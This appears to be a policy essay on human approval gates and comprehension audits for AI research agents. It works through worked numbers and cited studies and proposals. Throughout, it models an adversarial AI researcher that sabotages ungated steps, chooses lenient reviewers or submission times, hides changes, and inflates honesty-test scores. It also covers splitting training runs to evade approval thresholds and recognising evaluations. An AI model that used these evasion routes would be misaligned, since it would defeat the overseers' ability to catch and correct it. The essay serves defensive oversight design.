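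PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that the US Treasury is considering higher cash limits that would take into account how long a bank has known a customer. A long clean record is weaker evidence about an AI researcher that may be adversarial than about a bank customer, because a patient adversary would behave well for just as long if it expected a higher limit in return. Companies will still be tempted to relax their limits for research agents with such records.

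## Which decisions need a human gate and what the gate should demand

A company that relaxes its limits for agents with clean records is choosing which decisions no longer need a person. It can make that choice by comparing the harm a gate prevents with the cost of running the gate. Let p be the chance that a decision contains a harmful step, d the detection probability, and L the loss that people avoid if they detect the harm. A gate pays when

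p × d × L > cost of the gate.

The loss a gate prevents and the review time it requires should be measured in the same unit, such as hours of staff time. Suppose one decision in a thousand is harmful and reviewers detect 14% of the harmful ones, about the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's 1,053 testers refused. If a harmful decision would lose 10,000 hours, the gate saves an average of 1.4 hours per decision, so spending up to 1.4 hours reviewing each one is justified. The limit rises to 140 hours if the loss would be 1,000,000 hours.

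These limits also have to cover the time that work spends waiting and the good work that reviewers wrongly reject, so the review itself must take less time than they allow. Longer reviews also bring diminishing returns. Suppose one hour of review detects 14% of harmful steps and ten hours detect 40%. For the larger loss, the extra nine hours of review save another 260 hours on average, so they are well worthwhile. For the smaller loss, they save only 2.6 hours, so the reviewer should stop after an hour.

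### When the researcher reacts to the gates

The rule works well for honest errors because adding a gate doesn't change where bugs occur. An adversarial researcher chooses where to do harm, so p depends partly on where the gates are.

Suppose 1% of projects have an adversarial researcher that will sabotage one decision. Sabotage would cause a loss of 1,000,000 hours at release and 100,000 hours at an ordinary experiment. Without gates, the researcher chooses the release, and the average loss is 10,000 hours per project. The company then adds a release gate that detects 95% of sabotage. This reduces the expected loss from sabotaging the release to 50,000 hours, so the researcher sabotages the experiment instead. The average loss falls to 1,000 hours per project.

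The gate is therefore worth 9,000 hours per project. If the company had treated p as fixed at 1%, it would have estimated 9,500, which is only slightly too high. Once the release gate was in place, reviewers there would find no sabotage, and the company might make the serious mistake of concluding that p is zero and the gate is useless. If it removed the gate, the researcher would go back to sabotaging the release, and the average loss would rise back to 10,000 hours.

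Raising the detection rate at release above 90% doesn't reduce the risk, because the researcher can then expect to do more damage by targeting the experiment. Any further reduction requires a gate at the experiment. Overseers should therefore put the next gate where a researcher that knows about all the existing gates could do the most harm. They can often roughly estimate the loss L from sabotage, though they can rarely estimate its probability p.

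### Reversible and irreversible steps

L is usually small for a step that people can undo, provided somebody notices the problem. Suppose a bad change to an experiment wastes 100 hours if the team finds and reverses it, and 10,000 hours if nobody does. If the team would find it 90% of the time without a gate, the expected loss is 1,090 hours. If an adversarial researcher hides the change so well that the team would find it only 10% of the time, the expected loss is 9,010 hours. Even complete backups don't help if the company doesn't know which version to restore.

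Some steps can't be undone even if someone notices immediately. Nobody can recall data that has left the company or model weights that strangers have downloaded. A human needs to approve these steps before they run.

Flaws that enter a model through training are nearly as hard to undo. In the thousand-step project, a reviewer at the launch gate could remove a batch of corrupted training examples in an hour. After the run, the company would have to train the model again, and as Bodkin and colleagues point out, it might be unable to detect the flaw.

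The loss grows when the flawed model helps build another. If it has written training data for its successor, as Claude Sonnet 5 did for an early version of Opus 4.8, retraining the first model does not remove the flaw from the second. Pistillo and colleagues describe a possible "misalignment cycle", in which each generation is more capable than the last and inherits the misalignment of the agents that built it. A model therefore needs one human gate before its own training and another before it first contributes to another model's training.

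### Why a check on the finished model comes too late

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons this is not enough. A misaligned model could do serious harm while only the company is using it, for example by corrupting its successor. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and testing the model can't reveal those. The model may also recognise the test and behave differently. Apollo Research adds that final testing could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development.

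METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that using a model internally could already pose unacceptable risks, as could merely storing a powerful model's weights, because someone might steal them. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying a model's public release without also delaying its development and internal use. Delaying only the release reduces the risk from customers, but the company's own agents can still use the new model.

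Overseers of the thousand-step project should therefore treat the new model's first internal use as a release and give it its own gate. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a LessWrong post, proposes a legal version of this. A developer would file a fingerprint of the exact model weights with an auditor, then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, perhaps ten at first and eventually up to 90. An auditor could allow earlier use in an emergency, such as when a patched model is needed to stop a harmful one. Training could continue during the wait, because banning it would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing.

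Outside reviewers have also begun examining earlier stages. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether training encourages models to subvert oversight, whether models do so in tests or in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the relevant reasoning. They have the right to publish the limits of their access, but the announcement doesn't give them power to stop anything.

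### Separation of duties

Accountants have long separated duties so that the person who requests a payment can't also approve it. Likewise, the AI researcher should not set the approval criteria for a decision gate, choose the evidence or pick the reviewer.

An AI researcher that controls the criteria and the evidence can mislead through framing. Scientists who use AI agents have similar concerns about evidence. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, reports that checking the final answer is only part of the job. Scientists may also need to know which sources the agent omitted, whether it followed the requested method, and what information it accessed. A gate can require this information as standard, taken from the company's own logs.

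The choice of reviewer matters because some reviewers detect more harmful steps than others. Suppose a company has five reviewers, who detect 5%, 10%, 14%, 20% and 40% of harmful steps. If the company assigns them at random, they will detect about 18% on average. If an adversarial researcher can choose, it will pick the reviewer who detects 5%. It can get much the same result by submitting work when only that reviewer is on duty, so the company should also control when work is submitted.

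Even an independent reviewer may be choosing from options the researcher prepared. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which each person's AI agent was secretly assigned to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. They don't report how often people would have chosen it without the agent, so the size of the influence is unclear. For large decisions, reviewers could write down the options they see before reading the researcher's proposal.

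A company has the same conflict of interest when it judges its own models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded in a September 2026 essay that in the company's risk reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, sets out how to make outside evaluators independent. AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators or have other significant business with them, no payment should depend on what they find, and they should have full editorial control. But independence is of little use if nobody has to act on the findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if they have little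 influence on actual decisions.

### Comprehension audits

Someone who doesn't understand a piece of work can't meaningfully approve it. Bodkin and colleagues would therefore make understanding a condition for continuing. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors question the people responsible for a contribution, such as an experiment and its conclusions, a new dataset or a change to the training recipe. A contribution may include hundreds of agent runs, and whoever directed the work and accepted the results has to answer for all of it, however much AI did.

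Auditors have a limited budget and considerable freedom in what they select. They can choose a contribution because it is important or new, because review activity has fallen, or at random. To prepare, they read the code, experiment logs and decision records without telling the team. If they decide a meeting is unnecessary, they write a short report explaining why, but they can't skip contributions drawn at random.

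The team gets too little notice to cram. Its organisation proposes who will attend, and the auditors check the names against the work history and can require others to come. The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last 90 minutes. Staff may use AI to find and display their work but not to analyse it or produce answers, and they must say if an answer relies on something they learned after finishing the contribution. At least one person must be able to answer questions about each important aspect of the work.

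The auditors expect a thorough understanding of the design, the code and the research process, and good familiarity with the findings and their analysis. They don't expect anyone to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry fully can.

The auditors give one of three grades. A pass may come with optional advice. A conditional pass comes with a deadline for fixing a less critical gap. A single critical gap means a failure, and the company must then pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, including for internal use, until the auditors have verified a fix. A unit that keeps failing loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. A team that doesn't meet the auditors in time faces the same pause until it does. It can appeal to a review board, but restrictions stay in force during the appeal. Individuals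 face no discipline, because punishment would give them a reason to hide what they don't know.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate a failure with an invented case that Claude Fable drafted and they edited. A team has built a program that tests many versions of a model and automatically promotes the one with the best combined score. The team leader explains the design well. An auditor then asks what happens to a run that stops early, and the leader says the program excludes it. In fact, the code fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. Nobody in the room knows whether an incomplete run has ever been promoted, so the team fails the audit, even though every change to the code had been reviewed and every routine indicator looked healthy.

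The number of audits needed depends on how common such failures are. Bodkin and colleagues give these numbers for random selection:

| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The proposed pilot has 22 audits, enough for a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if 10% of contributions would fail. Two auditors would work full-time for about three months, or about 1,000 hours in total. The company would spend another 150 hours, bringing the total to roughly 52 hours per audit. The pilot's target is for two auditors to give the same grade 90% of the time, but no company has tried it, so nobody knows whether they would.

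### Review in open-source projects

Bodkin and colleagues examined whether human attention is declining by studying 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026.

The share of code changes that a second person reviewed stayed at about 80% where the study detected no AI use. It was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with detectable AI use, although that gap disappears if projects are weighted by their number of contributors. For changes from accounts that submitted them in very large numbers, the share that people reviewed fell from about half to less than 30% by 2026.

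Comments fell much more than reviews did. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level on changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% on other changes.

Comments per line may have fallen because reviewers had more code to read, not because they became careless. The median regular contributor submitted nearly three times as much code as before. The same number of comments on three times as much code would cut the rate per line to about a third, so the figures are roughly what we would expect if reviewers worked as hard as before but couldn't keep up. Public projects also differ from the private work of AI companies, and a reviewer can understand code without commenting on it.

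### What comprehension audits add against an adversary

Comprehension audits address a gradual loss of understanding across a company, and Bodkin and colleagues present them as a complement to automated checks on agents. They are weaker against hidden flaws, because people can understand a contribution and still miss a flaw in it. In the thousand-step project, the team might fully explain why the researcher removed questions from the honesty test and still not know that the removals inflated the score.

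A second invented case shows how much the two problems differ. An engineer sees a six-point swing on a benchmark, runs the test again, gets a normal result and reports only that one. The engineer can't justify excluding the first run and doesn't know what caused the swing. The team passes because the engineer understands what happened and made an error of judgement, not comprehension. That grade makes sense for the audit's purpose, but an unexplained swing could also be a trace of tampering, and an overseer who suspects an adversary would want to know the cause before approving the release.

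People may also have learned about the work from the AI researcher that did it. An adversarial researcher could give them a clear, detailed account that is wrong in one place, and they would repeat it fluently. Auditors should ask people to demonstrate their answers in the code and data, as the auditor did with the incomplete runs. Auditors may use AI to prepare, so they too need a model from a different source.

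Audits can still make sabotage harder, because a second group of experts reads the work and neither the researcher nor the team chose them. People who expect to answer for their work may also check it more carefully. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and deferred less to automation. Nobody has measured this effect on research reviewers, but if it raised the detection rate at gates from 14% to 28%, a gate that protects against a loss of 1,000,000 hours would save 280 hours instead of 140.

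If an audit's only benefit were a 14% chance of catching a harmful contribution, and one contribution in a thousand were harmful, the audit would be worth its 52 hours only where a harmful contribution would cause a loss of more than about 370,000 hours. A company that wants to use these audits against sabotage should therefore concentrate them on work that goes into its next model.

### Decisions that may not be delegated

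A company might reserve its most consequential decisions for people, however capable its agents become. In a 2024 statement that Bodkin and colleagues want companies to honour, the International Dialogues on AI Safety said that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Taken literally, this rule covers a large part of current AI research, so companies need a narrower list of decisions to reserve.

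Pistillo and colleagues suggest that such a list could include large training runs, deployments and reductions in agent oversight, as well as choosing which model version to develop further, deciding whether to continue or pause after a risk assessment, and retiring or replacing a model. Shutting down agents or training runs could also be on the list, but an automatic system may have to stop a dangerous agent before anyone can respond. It would be safer to let machines stop work and require a human decision to restart it.

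According to the same report, it is unclear which decisions companies have committed to reserve for humans. Anthropic is considering a requirement for human approval of "certain decisions" but hasn't said which ones. A list would let outsiders check whether the company follows the requirement. Pistillo and colleagues also want companies to disclose every case in which an AI agent made a decision reserved for humans. An agent might do this by accident. It could also avoid a size threshold for human approval by splitting a large training run into smaller ones, so the threshold has to apply to the total.

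### Anthropic's 14-day wait

In November 2026 Anthropic began experimenting with a voluntary rule for one such decision. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes this rule and outlines principles for AI legislation, including a speed limit on using AI to improve AI. It also proposes a legal waiting period for all companies, initially 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. Separately, Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

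Most of the debate has been about how much the wait would slow AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a 14-day wait for every new model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both estimates come from the same forecasting model, so they don't independently confirm each other. Both delays are short compared with the effort to control AI. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate for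 a company that Häggström believes is on course for catastrophe.

A short delay to research is partly an advantage for the design of gates. Gould and Bostock explain that progress slows little because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Overseers therefore get two weeks to examine the new model with only a modest slowdown. Lifland also sees value in practising the technique before a longer wait becomes necessary.

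Under the rule as Amodei states it, the ban on capabilities research ends after 14 days whether or not anyone has approved the model, so it is a waiting period rather than a decision gate. It would be a gate if the ban continued until a named person had read the test results and agreed to lift it. The rule also covers only capabilities research. A project to make models more honest might count as safety research, in which case a new model could start on it immediately, and an adversarial researcher would have plenty of opportunities to do harm there. Someone other than the team that wants to use the model should decide whether a project counts as capabilities or safety research.

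### The cost of delay and the case for automatic checks

One strong argument against adding human gates is the delay they cause. Waiting for people already accounts for about 80% of the time in Anthropic's Claude sessions. If a task takes 100 minutes, 80 of them spent waiting, agents that work ten times as fast will shorten it only to 82 minutes. Halving the wait instead would shorten it to 60. Pistillo and colleagues note that each remaining human step therefore takes up a larger share of the total time as the rest of the work speeds up.

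The 80% figure probably overstates how much waiting slows research, because one person can have many sessions open and an idle session may delay nothing important. But even a small delay can outweigh the benefit of a gate on a minor decision. With the numbers from this section's rule, a gate that protects against a loss of 10,000 hours saves 1.4 hours on average. If a request waits overnight and that delays two people by an hour each, the gate wastes more time than it saves.

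Competitors may also refuse to accept the delay. AI companies expect that an early advantage could grow "into a durable lead in AI itself", a phrase Pistillo and colleagues quote. If a careful company falls behind, its gates will cover a smaller share of the most advanced research. Amodei's 14 days are much shorter than the wait proposed for a law that would bind everyone, as one would expect from a company worried about rivals. Bodkin and colleagues expect the same pressure to weaken comprehension audits, and they consider an outside requirement on all leading companies the strongest remedy.

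An automatic check can also be better than a tired person, as the classifier in Anthropic's experiment was, and it doesn't make anyone wait. Requiring human approval for routine steps would slow research and worsen detection.

A company can run automatic checks on every step and have people review only the few decisions that could cause very large or irreversible losses. The gate rule shows how few decisions need a person. Suppose one decision in a thousand is harmful, a classifier blocks 89% of those, as Anthropic's did, and a person then detects 5% of the rest, about the rate testers achieved on the commands the classifier missed. Human review then saves an average of about three minutes per decision if a harmful one would cause a loss of 10,000 hours, and five and a half hours if the loss would be 1,000,000 hours.

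Human review is worth more than that against an adversary that has learned what the classifier misses. If all of its harmful steps get past the classifier, the same review saves 50 hours for the larger loss. Review is worth still more if people don't just repeat the classifier's check of whether a command is dangerous. They can instead ask who chose the honesty test, what the researcher left out of its report and whether the company could still undo the decision a month later.
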